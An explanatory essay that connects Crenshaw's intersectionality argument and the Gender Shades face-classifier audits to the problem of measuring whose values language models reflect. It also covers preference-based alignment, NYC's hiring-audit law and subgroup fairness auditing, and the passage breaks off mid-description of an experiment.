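# What intersectional fairness audits can teach about measuring whose values AI reflects

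## What are intersectionality and pluralistic value alignment?

Intersectionality is the thesis that people who belong to several disadvantaged groups can face harms that analyzing one group at a time does not reveal. It comes from American legal scholarship of the late 1980s. Pluralistic alignment, a newer idea from artificial intelligence research, means building AI systems that serve people with differing values instead of one averaged set of preferences. Both ideas bear on the question of whose values a language model reflects. Researchers often study this by sorting people by a single attribute, such as sex, religion or nationality, and comparing the model's answers with those of each group. US courts sorted people in much the same way when they heard discrimination claims, and the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, used three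 of their decisions to show how this can go wrong.

### Three lawsuits

All three cases arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women sued over layoffs at GM's plant in St. Louis. The Eighth Circuit's appeal decision, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), gives the facts. Until May 1970, GM kept women off most of the assembly line, citing a state law that limited their working day to nine hours. It employed some women to make seats and upholstery in the cushion room, but none of them was Black. The only Black woman who worked at the plant before 1970 was a janitor. GM then hired 6 Black women for production in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. When a recession came, GM followed the "last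 hired, first fired" rule it had agreed with the union. The layoffs of January 1974 cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman in production lost her job.

The plaintiffs asked the district court to hear their case as Black women. The judge refused, reasoning that combining race and sex would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had never intended. The women could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. The judge then rejected the sex claim on its merits, partly on the grounds that GM's seniority system could not be carrying past sex discrimination forward because the company had hired women, who were white, before the Act took effect.

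The judge thought the race claim viable and wanted it joined to *Mosley*, another suit against GM. When the judge in *Mosley* would not take it, the court dismissed the claim without prejudice, so the women could bring it again. Short retellings of the case often say, not quite accurately, that the judge saw no race discrimination either, because GM employed Black men. The *Mosley* plaintiffs later won part of their case, but Crenshaw notes that the litigation never dealt with the seniority system. When the women appealed, the Eighth Circuit declined to endorse all of the district court's reasoning, upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent the rest back.

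One of the district judge's worries was that recognizing Black women as a class would open the way to endless new classes, one for every combination of attributes. The number of combinations does grow quickly. If each of the five attributes in Title VII had only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and ten such attributes would give 1,024. Each combination is an intersectional subgroup, or cell, and many cells contain very few people. The number of cells and their small size make it hard to check them all, but that has no bearing on whether GM had wronged Black women.

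Tommie Moore, a Black woman who worked for Hughes Helicopters in California, ran into something like the opposite obstacle. She wanted to sue on behalf of a broader class of women and Black employees, but the courts let her represent only Black women. She had complained to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as a Black woman and never simply as a woman, which made the judges doubt that she would represent white women adequately. Her testimony also suggested she did not think Hughes discriminated against Black men in choosing supervisors. The Ninth Circuit's *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, Inc., a Div. of Summa Corp* (1983) reproduces her figures. The top six pay grades in her bargaining unit held 245 workers in September 1976 and 435 in June 1979. None of them was a Black woman on any of the four dates in her table, although Black women averaged 4.9 percent of the unit.

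So Moore had to prove her case with the statistics of a small group, and the result depended almost entirely on the choice of benchmark. A benchmark of 4.9 percent predicts about 21 Black women among the 435. But the court counted only Black women qualified for the jobs, and Crenshaw reports that it relied on a Los Angeles figure of 0.2 percent for comparable occupations. That figure predicts fewer than one, so a count of zero is not evidence of discrimination (even if the 0.2 percent was partly a result of other employers' hiring). Among supervisors, two promotions would have brought Black women up to the expected number, and the court would not infer discrimination from so small a gap.

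*Payne v. Travenol* (Fifth Circuit, 1982) concerned a pharmaceutical plant in Cleveland, Mississippi, that had employed no Black workers until the mid-1960s. Two Black women and a Black man sued on behalf of all Black employees and applicants. After the man withdrew, the trial court removed Black men from the class because it saw a conflict of interest. Until 1968 the plant had sought only men as material handlers and only women as assemblers, who earned less, so the men stood to lose if the women proved sex discrimination. The court later found race discrimination at the plant but granted a remedy only to Black women.

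Crenshaw attributes this to a narrow view of what the members of a class have in common. The appeal judges had stronger reasons than her explanation suggests. The conflict over the handlers' jobs was real, and the judges warned other courts not to lightly reject a Black woman's claim to represent all Black people and all women. They added that the usual solution is to split the class into subclasses, but no Black man remained among the plaintiffs to lead one.

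### Crenshaw's argument

From these cases Crenshaw draws an argument about how lawyers, and people generally, think about discrimination. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Discrimination law assumes a discriminator who picks out one category, such as women, and treats everyone in it alike.
2. Differences within a category therefore count against a claim. If white women got jobs, sex was not the obstacle. If Black men and Black women fared differently, their interests conflict.
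3. To succeed, a claimant has to show that she would have had fair treatment but for one characteristic.
4. The people best placed to show this are those with a single disadvantage: white women in sex cases, Black men or better-off Black people in race cases. Their experience becomes the standard for what sex discrimination and race discrimination are.
5. Black women get protection only so far as their experience resembles that of white women or of Black men.
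6. Often it does not, because the combined experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".
7. It is therefore not enough to add Black women to the existing categories. Law, feminist theory and antiracist politics have to rebuild those categories, starting from the people who carry several disadvantages at once.

Crenshaw calls the reasoning in steps 1 to 3 a single-axis framework. Step 4 is surprising because a category that looks general, such as "women", turns out to be modeled on the most privileged people in it. Crenshaw points out that when a white man sues for reverse discrimination, his claim usually combines race and sex too, since white women can't point to race discrimination against them and Black men can't point to sex discrimination. Yet she found no case in which a court had rejected a white man's claim on the grounds that Congress did not mean to protect combinations.

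She argues that the same thing happens outside the courts. Feminist writers of the time often said that society teaches everyone to see men as powerful and women as dependent and passive. This had some force as a description of white Americans, but white society did not see Black men as powerful or Black women as passive, and Black women had long been far more likely than white women to work outside the home. So a claim about women in general described only most of them. This part of the article comes closest to the subject of values because it concerns what people believe and expect of one another, rather than an employer's decisions.

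Crenshaw criticizes the court in *DeGraffenreid* for not treating Black women as different from white women, and the court in *Moore* for treating them as too different. She anticipates the objection that these criticisms are inconsistent and answers it by comparing discrimination to traffic through an intersection, the image that gave the thesis its name. Traffic flows in all directions, and an accident can come from any of them or from several at once. Similarly, Black women sometimes suffer discrimination much as white women do and sometimes much as Black men do. Often they suffer both kinds together, and sometimes they suffer discrimination specifically as Black women, in a form that is not the sum of the two. Step 6 is therefore a stronger claim than the one she makes elsewhere in the same article, where the harm exceeds the sum only in some cases. The difference matters for measurement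 because an analyst could use separate figures for women and Black people to predict a harm that merely adds up, but not a harm peculiar to Black women.

Three opinions are thin evidence of how courts in general behaved. Crenshaw herself calls her review cursory and mentions courts that had ruled the other way. But steps 1 to 5 concern the logic of a test, and one clear case is enough to show that logic. *DeGraffenreid* shows how an employer can answer a complaint from Black women it did not hire by pointing to its record of hiring white women. The weakest step is probably the last, Crenshaw's argument that if reform began with the most disadvantaged, people with only one disadvantage would benefit as well. *Payne* is an awkward case for this argument, since part of what the Black women sought there would have come at the expense of Black men.

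Both the idea and the legal problem predate her article and outlasted it. *Intersectionality and Title VII* (Mayeri, 2015) traces the idea to an April 1964 memorandum in which the lawyer Pauli Murray urged Congress to keep the ban on sex discrimination in the bill. Without it, Murray wrote, the law would mainly help Black men, and a Black woman could rarely tell whether an employer had rejected her for her race or for her sex. Later courts were more receptive than the one in *DeGraffenreid*. In 1980 the Fifth Circuit held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women fairly, and by the mid-1990s most courts no longer dismissed combined claims automatically. These claims remained hard to win, however, and Mayeri cites a 2011 study in which plaintiffs who brought them were half as likely to succeed as others. That comparison alone cannot separate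 judges' reluctance from differences in the strength of the cases.

### How a language model acquires values

A language model has values in the modest sense that it tends to favor some answers over others on questions where people disagree. It gets these tendencies in stages. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. If most people who wrote about a question took one side and a minority took the other, this training pushes the model to produce the two views in roughly those proportions. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers so that it follows instructions.

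The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, brings in people's preferences directly. Human raters see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. From many thousands of such comparisons developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

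P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices that the raters made. The language model then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

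This formula has no term for the person who made the choice. Suppose that 1,000 people compare A and B, and 600 prefer A. The best-fitting difference in scores is the logarithm of 600/400, or about 0.41, and further training pushes the model toward A for every user. Suppose also that 20 of the 1,000 are Muslim women, all of whom chose B. If all 20 had chosen A instead, the difference would have been 0.49, and training would still have pushed the model toward A. Whether these women agreed with the majority or unanimously opposed it has little effect on the reward model.

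In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that methods of this kind fit a model to the average preference and so treat disagreement as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a paper on AI in organizations' decisions, likewise warns that aggregating preferences may build a single consensus value system into a model.

Developers also steer models with written principles. In constitutional AI, a method the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own responses based on a list of principles. A model, instead of human raters, then picks which of two responses fits the principles better, and those choices train the reward model. The values then come largely from whoever wrote the list and from how a model interprets it. People can at least inspect the principles, unlike the preferences of a thousand raters. But a principle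 such as "respect the user's religion" doesn't specify whose understanding of that religion the model should follow.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

What would it take for a model to serve people who disagree? Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of pluralism.

**Overton pluralism** means that the model lays out the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the political science term "Overton window", the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. Someone who asks whether to move an aging parent into a care home would get the main considerations that thoughtful people raise on each side, without a single verdict. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language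 Models* (2026) describes a way to train even one small model to answer this way.

Someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and if they draw the window badly, the model may give fringe views undue weight. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could survey a population and set a minimum level of support for an answer to be included. This rule can exclude the views of small subgroups. If the minimum is 5 percent, people who make up 1 percent of those surveyed cannot get an answer included on their own, even if they all hold it.

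**Steerable pluralism** means that the model faithfully takes up a particular perspective on request. Given a query and an attribute, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value, it produces a response consistent with that attribute. A teacher might ask how a utilitarian would judge a case and then how a Kantian would. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes cultural alignment as a popular use and personalization, where the model adapts to one user's values, as another. With persona prompting, a user or researcher tells the model to answer as a person with stated characteristics.

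"Faithfully" is the difficult part of this definition. In one domain that *Whose Alignment?* examined, models made decisions with similar accuracy but differed widely in how well their decision process matched an organization's policy, so a correct output was weak evidence that a model had adopted the perspective. Steering by broad attributes also risks stereotyping. Citing Crenshaw, Sorensen and colleagues write that evaluators may need to consider attributes together in some cases. Their definition allows this because the attribute a can be a set of several attributes, but they do not say which cases require it or how an evaluator would recognize one.

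**Distributional pluralism** means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60 percent of a country's adults favor a policy, 30 percent oppose it and 10 percent are unsure, the model's answers over many runs should split the same way. This suits researchers who want to test a survey on a model before giving it to people. It suits customer service much less, and it can conflict with Overton pluralism, because a model that matches a population's proportions will often give only the majority view.

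This form is the easiest of the three to measure, and Sorensen and colleagues tested it. They put questions from international opinion surveys to several models before and after alignment training, and compared the answers with those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. After alignment, the distance from American answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. For GPT-3 it barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42, and on a separate personality questionnaire GPT-3's distance fell. The increases fit the account of preference training above, in which a 60–40 split becomes a push toward the majority's answer. But these models are several generations old, and nationality was the only attribute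 tested, since the surveys compared models with whole nations and the questionnaire compared them with a global population.

A more careful evaluator might add comparisons by sex and by religion. But even if the model's answers match those of women and those of Muslims, the evaluator hasn't checked whether they match those of Muslim women.

We can learn less about Muslim women from a figure for Muslims and a figure for women than it seems, because each is a marginal, a figure for one attribute with the others averaged out. Suppose half of all Muslims agree with some statement and half of all Muslims are women. Every Muslim woman might agree and every Muslim man disagree, or the reverse, or anything in between. The figure for women hardly narrows this down. If 56 percent of women agree and Muslim women are 2 percent of all women, the share of Muslim women who agree could be anywhere from zero,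 if about 57 percent of other women agree, to 100 percent, if about 55 percent do. A model could therefore match both marginals exactly and still give the opposite of Muslim women's answers.

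## What did the Gender Shades audit find, and what did it change?

To know how a system treats the people in one cell, an evaluator has to measure that cell. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did this for software that several large companies were selling to developers to guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The project began as Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, her own struggles with face detection systems inspired it.

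### Building the benchmark

Earlier audits of face software for bias were mostly single-axis, testing one attribute at a time, and researchers had few photographs of darker-skinned people. One standard set of celebrity faces was an estimated 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent White, so a reported accuracy of 97.35 percent on it was weak evidence of accuracy on other groups. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had found that gender classifiers did worse on women than on men. It had also examined ethnicity, using country of origin as a proxy, but none of the ten places it used was in Africa or the Caribbean.

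Buolamwini and Gebru first measured how skewed two existing datasets were. They labeled the people in them using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin from type I, the lightest, to type VI, the darkest. They grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly because estimates from photographs can easily be off by one type. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2 percent of the Adience dataset and 79.6 percent of IJB-A, a US government benchmark intended to be geographically diverse. Darker-skinned women were 4.4 percent of IJB-A, or about 22 people out of 500, too few for a reliable error rate.

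The Gender Shades researchers built their own dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations lie toward opposite ends of the skin-type scale. Official portraits are also easy to classify because the lighting is steady and the sitter cooperates, so errors on them are hard to excuse. A dermatologist made the final decision on skin types, and the researchers labeled gender based on names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the dataset.

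### The error rates

In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru tested the classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service from the Chinese company Megvii. These are the percentages of faces that each classifier got wrong:

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 567 | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 703 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
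| Darker skin | 589 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 681 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

(The paper calls its accuracy figure "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of faces labeled female that really are female. The published numbers fit together only if the figure is the share of each group's faces that the classifier labeled correctly, so Buolamwini and Gebru seem to have swapped the names of two metrics. The error rates themselves are unaffected.)

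Microsoft's classifier was 93.7 percent accurate overall, but its error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8 percent. Results broken down only by gender or only by skin type would have hidden much of this gap, since the error rate was 10.7 percent for all women and 12.9 percent for all darker-skinned people. Both figures average darker-skinned women with people on whom the classifier did much better. The women's figure, for example, combines 271 darker-skinned women with 296 lighter-skinned women, whose error rate was 1.7 percent. The IBM and Face++ classifiers were wrong for more than a third of darker-skinned women, on a task where random guessing would be wrong half the time.

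Marginal error rates can mislead in the other direction too, by making a problem with darker-skinned women look like a general problem with dark skin. Face++ misclassified 16.5 percent of darker-skinned people and 4.7 percent of lighter-skinned people, but the whole gap came from women. Its error rate for darker-skinned men was only 0.7 percent, slightly lower than for lighter-skinned men.

The marginal error rates also depend on who is in the benchmark. If Microsoft's classifier had the same error rate in each of the four cells but were tested on a dataset with IJB-A's mix of people, its overall error would fall from 6.3 percent to 2.2 percent. Its error for women would fall from 10.7 percent to 5.1 percent, because fewer than one in five of the women would have darker skin. It would still misclassify one in five darker-skinned women.

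Differences in the photographs, rather than the faces, might explain these results. Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the benchmark were African and most of the lighter-skinned people were European, and the African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, whose portraits were consistent and included 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people. Microsoft's classifier got 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no other errors. Face++ got 36.0 percent of these women wrong, and IBM got 33.1 percent wrong.

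This mostly rules out photo quality as the explanation, although the perfect score on lighter-skinned South African women is weak evidence because there were only about 27 of them. The result does not show that skin color itself causes the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with facial shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the companies' training data.

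### What the audit needed

Each portrait had a gender label, so the researchers could check whether a classifier's answer was wrong. They knew, or at least had good grounds to think they knew, the gender of each member of parliament. Most questions about values have no such label to check an answer against.

Gender Shades also deliberately included more people from rare subgroups. A random sample of 1,270 people from a population like IJB-A's would have included about 56 darker-skinned women instead of 271. Parliamentary websites made this cheap, but finding several hundred members of a small group and asking them what they value usually costs much more.

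"Gender Shades" named the companies it audited, which were Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Auditors had often kept vendors anonymous, which gives no particular company a reason to act. The three companies received a copy of the paper with their names removed on December 19, 2017. The *New York Times* reported the results the following February and included the names.

### The second audit

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. By then all three companies had released new versions of their software. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the original audit had not covered. The percentages of faces misclassified were roughly as follows:

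| Company | Everyone, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 4.4 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 6.6 | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 8.7 | 31.4 |

Amazon's and Kairos's classifiers made no errors on lighter-skinned men, while darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at every company. Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points at the three companies the first audit had named, and the fixes did not make results worse for other groups.

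The audit may have caused these improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they released their updates, and the largest gains were for the subgroup the audit had singled out. However, that subgroup also had the most room to improve. Since nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, we can't tell whether they were improving more slowly or had started from a worse position. IBM's 2018 result was also not far ahead of Kairos's. The comparison fits the view that public naming works, but the evidence is limited because the control group was only two unnamed companies, each measured once.

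The companies may also have tuned their software to this particular test. They did not have the benchmark, but the paper described it well enough for anyone to rebuild it. IBM ran its own version and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. The difference came largely from IBM counting only the faces on which its classifier was at least 99 percent confident. In the original audit, its classifier had been least confident about darker-skinned women, so dropping uncertain cases can remove many of the errors in the worst-served group.

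Despite progress on one task, disparities remained in others. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on verification, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm, and African American women regularly had the highest rates.

IBM tried to address the gaps by assembling a dataset called Diversity in Faces, using Flickr photographs whose owners had never agreed to that use. During the protests over racism in June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would also retire the gender-guessing feature itself. The audit was one of several influences on these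 decisions, and the protests were probably a stronger one.

### Objections to the audit

Some critics object that the audit sorted everyone into male and female. Buolamwini and Gebru agree that this view of gender is reductive and leaves out transgender people. They reply that the products returned only those two labels, and that the companies did not specify in their documentation whether the labels referred to gender identity or biological sex. This is a good defense of the test, since an auditor has to score a product on the task it performs, but it doesn't excuse the product. A classifier could score perfectly on the benchmark and still mislabel every nonbinary person it was used on.

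The audit also measured skin type, while Crenshaw's argument was about Black women. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type because people who identify as Black in the United States have many different skin tones, because racial categories vary between countries and over time, and because default camera settings favor lighter skin. This is a sensible choice for a question about images, since a camera records skin and not ancestry.

 

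Using skin type instead of race has drawbacks, though. The scale is coarse at the darker end, since three of its six types cover people whom others would see as White. Results about skin type also cannot show how a system treats people because of their race when it uses data other than photographs, such as job applications or survey answers.

A third objection is that software that recognizes Black women more reliably may mainly help the police to watch them. Buolamwini and Gebru cite research showing that US police face recognition networks covered at least 117 million Americans, and that police were more likely to stop African Americans and run searches on their faces. One reply is that errors also do harm, because a false match can turn an innocent person into a suspect. Another is that the audit gave evidence to people who wanted less face recognition. Civil rights groups cited it in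 campaigns against police use, and San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville were among the cities that restricted or banned the technology. Both replies have some force, but neither shows that error rates are the right measure of whether police should use the software at all. Raji and Buolamwini accept that the technology could still be abused after the accuracy gaps close.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

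The district judge in *DeGraffenreid* refused to let five women combine claims of race and sex discrimination, but New York City now requires employers to consider race and sex in combination when they check certain hiring software for bias. The requirement comes from the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year and post a summary of the results.

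The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) made clear that auditors must calculate results separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a category / selection rate of the most selected category

If a tool advances 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. For tools that give scores, the ratio uses the share of each category scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

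A worked example in the City of New York's rule shows why figures for sex and race combined matter. A tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but 0.33 for Asian women, of whom only 3 of 12 scored above the median. Part of the drop occurs because the combined table compares everyone with a higher-scoring category than the separate tables do. If Asian women were compared with the category used for race alone, their ratio would be 0.39, still far below the ratios for women and for Asian applicants.

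The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but the auditor must justify this and still publish the number of applicants and their selection or scoring rate. In the rule's other example, every ratio for sex alone or race alone is above 0.8. In the combined table, which has 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women. An auditor could omit that ratio because the group has only 17 applicants. There is a case for omitting it, since the tool selected 7 of the 17 and one more selection would have raised the ratio to about 0.90.

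But a percentage is the wrong kind of cutoff, because a rate's reliability depends on how many people it covers, not their share of the data. In the "culture fit" example, the auditor has to report the ratio for a cell of four people because they are 2.4 percent of the sample. In a dataset of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit the ratio for a cell of 1,900 because they are only 1.9 percent.

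For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53 percent of them, at least one ratio for race or for race and sex combined was below 0.8. No ratio for sex alone was that low. Auditors often used the 2 percent exception to omit ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants.

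Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 on the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to the category in question. If those applicants resembled the others, 28 percent could. Some auditors had no real applicants and used test data. One used scores from a random number generator, which cannot be used to measure how a tool treats anyone.

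Enforcement has been weak. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies and knew of no action by the city against any employer. The small number of audits does not prove that employers broke the law, since each employer largely decides for itself whether the law covers its software. But in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one.

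The city has since promised to do better, and its consumer and worker protection department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to inventory their automated hiring tools.

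## How can a system treat every group equally and still fail a subgroup?

The separate error rates for women and for darker-skinned people in *Gender Shades* were at least high enough to raise suspicion. Separate rates can also look perfect. Suppose a lender's customers are half Black and half white, and half men and half women, with equal numbers in all four cells. Its classifier approves every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. The approval rates are:

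| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A lender could approve men and women at the same rate, and Black and white customers at the same rate, while rejecting every Black woman and every white man. An auditor who checked sex and race separately would find no difference. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) uses this pattern to introduce fairness gerrymandering, in which a classifier meets a fairness test on each listed group but violates it on a subgroup formed by combining them.

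Error rates can hide the problem in the same way. If half the people in each cell would repay a loan, the false positive rate (the share of would-be defaulters who are approved) is also 50 percent for each race and each gender, but it is either 100 percent or zero in each cell.

A lender could do this deliberately to pass an audit, but it can also happen by accident. A developer might train a classifier to be accurate while requiring equal rates for men and women and for Black and white people. Neither requirement applies to combinations of race and gender, so training can meet both by offsetting a low rate for Black women with high rates for Black men and white women.

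### Subgroup fairness

The remedy that Kearns and colleagues propose is to apply the test to a very large collection of subgroups at once. Their main definition, statistical parity subgroup fairness, requires that for every subgroup in the collection

share of the population × |subgroup's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a limit that the auditor chooses. In the lender's case, men make up half the population and have no gap, so their figure is 0.5 × 0 = 0. Black women are a quarter of the population and their rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so theirs is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A second version of the definition uses false positive rates, and the share then counts only people whose true label is negative, such as customers who would not repay.

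Multiplying a group's gap by its share of the population makes the result easier to estimate, because a small group's rate is unreliable but its weighted gap can't be far off. However, the weighted gap for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population can never exceed 0.01, no matter how badly the system treats that group. Critics consider this a serious flaw.

The collection of subgroups cannot include every possible set of people, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it got wrong, and an auditor can always draw up that set afterward. So the auditor chooses a class of rules and considers only the subgroups those rules can define from the protected attributes. The simplest rules are combinations such as "Black and female". Kearns and colleagues note that Facebook's hate speech policy protected any group defined by a combination of listed attributes,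 including race, sex, religious affiliation and serious disability. A richer class is linear threshold rules, which add up a person's attributes with chosen weights and include everyone whose total exceeds a cutoff. They suit numerical attributes such as age.

Even simple combinations of attributes quickly become too numerous to check one by one. Five two-valued attributes produce 32 cells, or 242 groups if we include those that leave some attributes open, such as all women over 60 of any religion. Ten attributes produce 59,048 groups, and twenty produce about 3.5 billion. Linear threshold rules can define infinitely many. Because of the weighting, the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so the obstacle is computing time.

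### Auditing as a learning problem

An auditor who can't check every subgroup needs a way to search for the worst one. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to the problem of weak agnostic learning. In agnostic learning, an algorithm gets labeled examples and a class of rules, and has to find the rule that best predicts the labels, even if none predicts them well. In the weak version, if some rule beats random guessing by a clear margin, the algorithm only has to find one that beats it by a smaller margin.

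To turn an audit into this problem, the auditor treats the classifier's decisions as the labels and tries to predict them from the protected attributes alone. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all people but a larger proportion of one subgroup. The auditor can guess that it accepts everyone in the subgroup and rejects everyone else. The probability that a guess is right is

1/2 + 2 × share × gap

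In the lender's case, guessing "approved" for Black men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 75 percent of the time, since 1/2 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75. It is wrong only for white women. Guessing by race alone or by gender alone is right half the time, no better than chance. An auditor can therefore find a subgroup with a large weighted gap by finding a rule that predicts decisions, and vice versa.

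Agnostic learning is hard even for simple combinations and linear threshold rules, so under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can audit every classifier on every dataset. In *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, Huang and Juba (2026) prove that auditing stays hard even on well-behaved datasets, where each attribute follows a bell curve independently of the others and each subgroup is the set of people on one side of a plane through the center of the population. The classifier's decisions can still follow any pattern. If Learning With Errors, a problem from cryptography, is as hard as their proof assumes, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a subgroup with even a small fraction of the worst subgroup's unfairness.

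These theorems describe how computing time grows with the number of attributes. An auditor with three or four attributes can still list every cell in a moment. With more attributes, the auditor can search for badly treated subgroups using methods such as logistic regression, which people already use on learning problems that are hard in theory, often with good results. Anyone can confirm a subgroup found this way by calculating its rate, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

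### The Learner and the Auditor

Finding an unfair subgroup doesn't fix the classifier, and a fix for one subgroup may harm another. Kearns and colleagues treat the repair as a game between two algorithms. The Learner picks classifiers to minimize errors plus penalties for unfairness, and the Auditor picks subgroups to make the penalties as large as possible. The version they tested, which equalizes false positive rates, goes roughly like this:

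1. The Learner starts with some classifier.
2. The Auditor takes the average behavior of all the classifiers so far and searches for the subgroup with the largest weighted gap. If the gap is above γ, the Auditor penalizes it. If not, there is no penalty this round.
3. The Learner trains a new classifier against the average of all the penalties so far. If a subgroup's false positive rate has been too high, a false positive for one of its members now costs more, and a false positive for anyone else costs slightly less.
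4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for thousands of rounds.
5. The final system makes each decision with a classifier drawn at random from all those the Learner has trained.

Old penalties stay in the average, so the Learner gains little by moving unfairness from one subgroup to another and back. A drawback of the random draw in step 5 is that two people with identical records can get different decisions.

If both algorithms could search perfectly, the game would approach the most accurate mixture of classifiers that keeps every subgroup within the limit. Perfect search isn't available, so the experiments used linear regression for both. The data described 1,994 US communities with 122 features, and the task was to predict which had high rates of violent crime. Eighteen features counted as protected, including the percentage of residents in several racial groups and those groups' average incomes. A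 classifier that always predicted low crime would be wrong 30 percent of the time.

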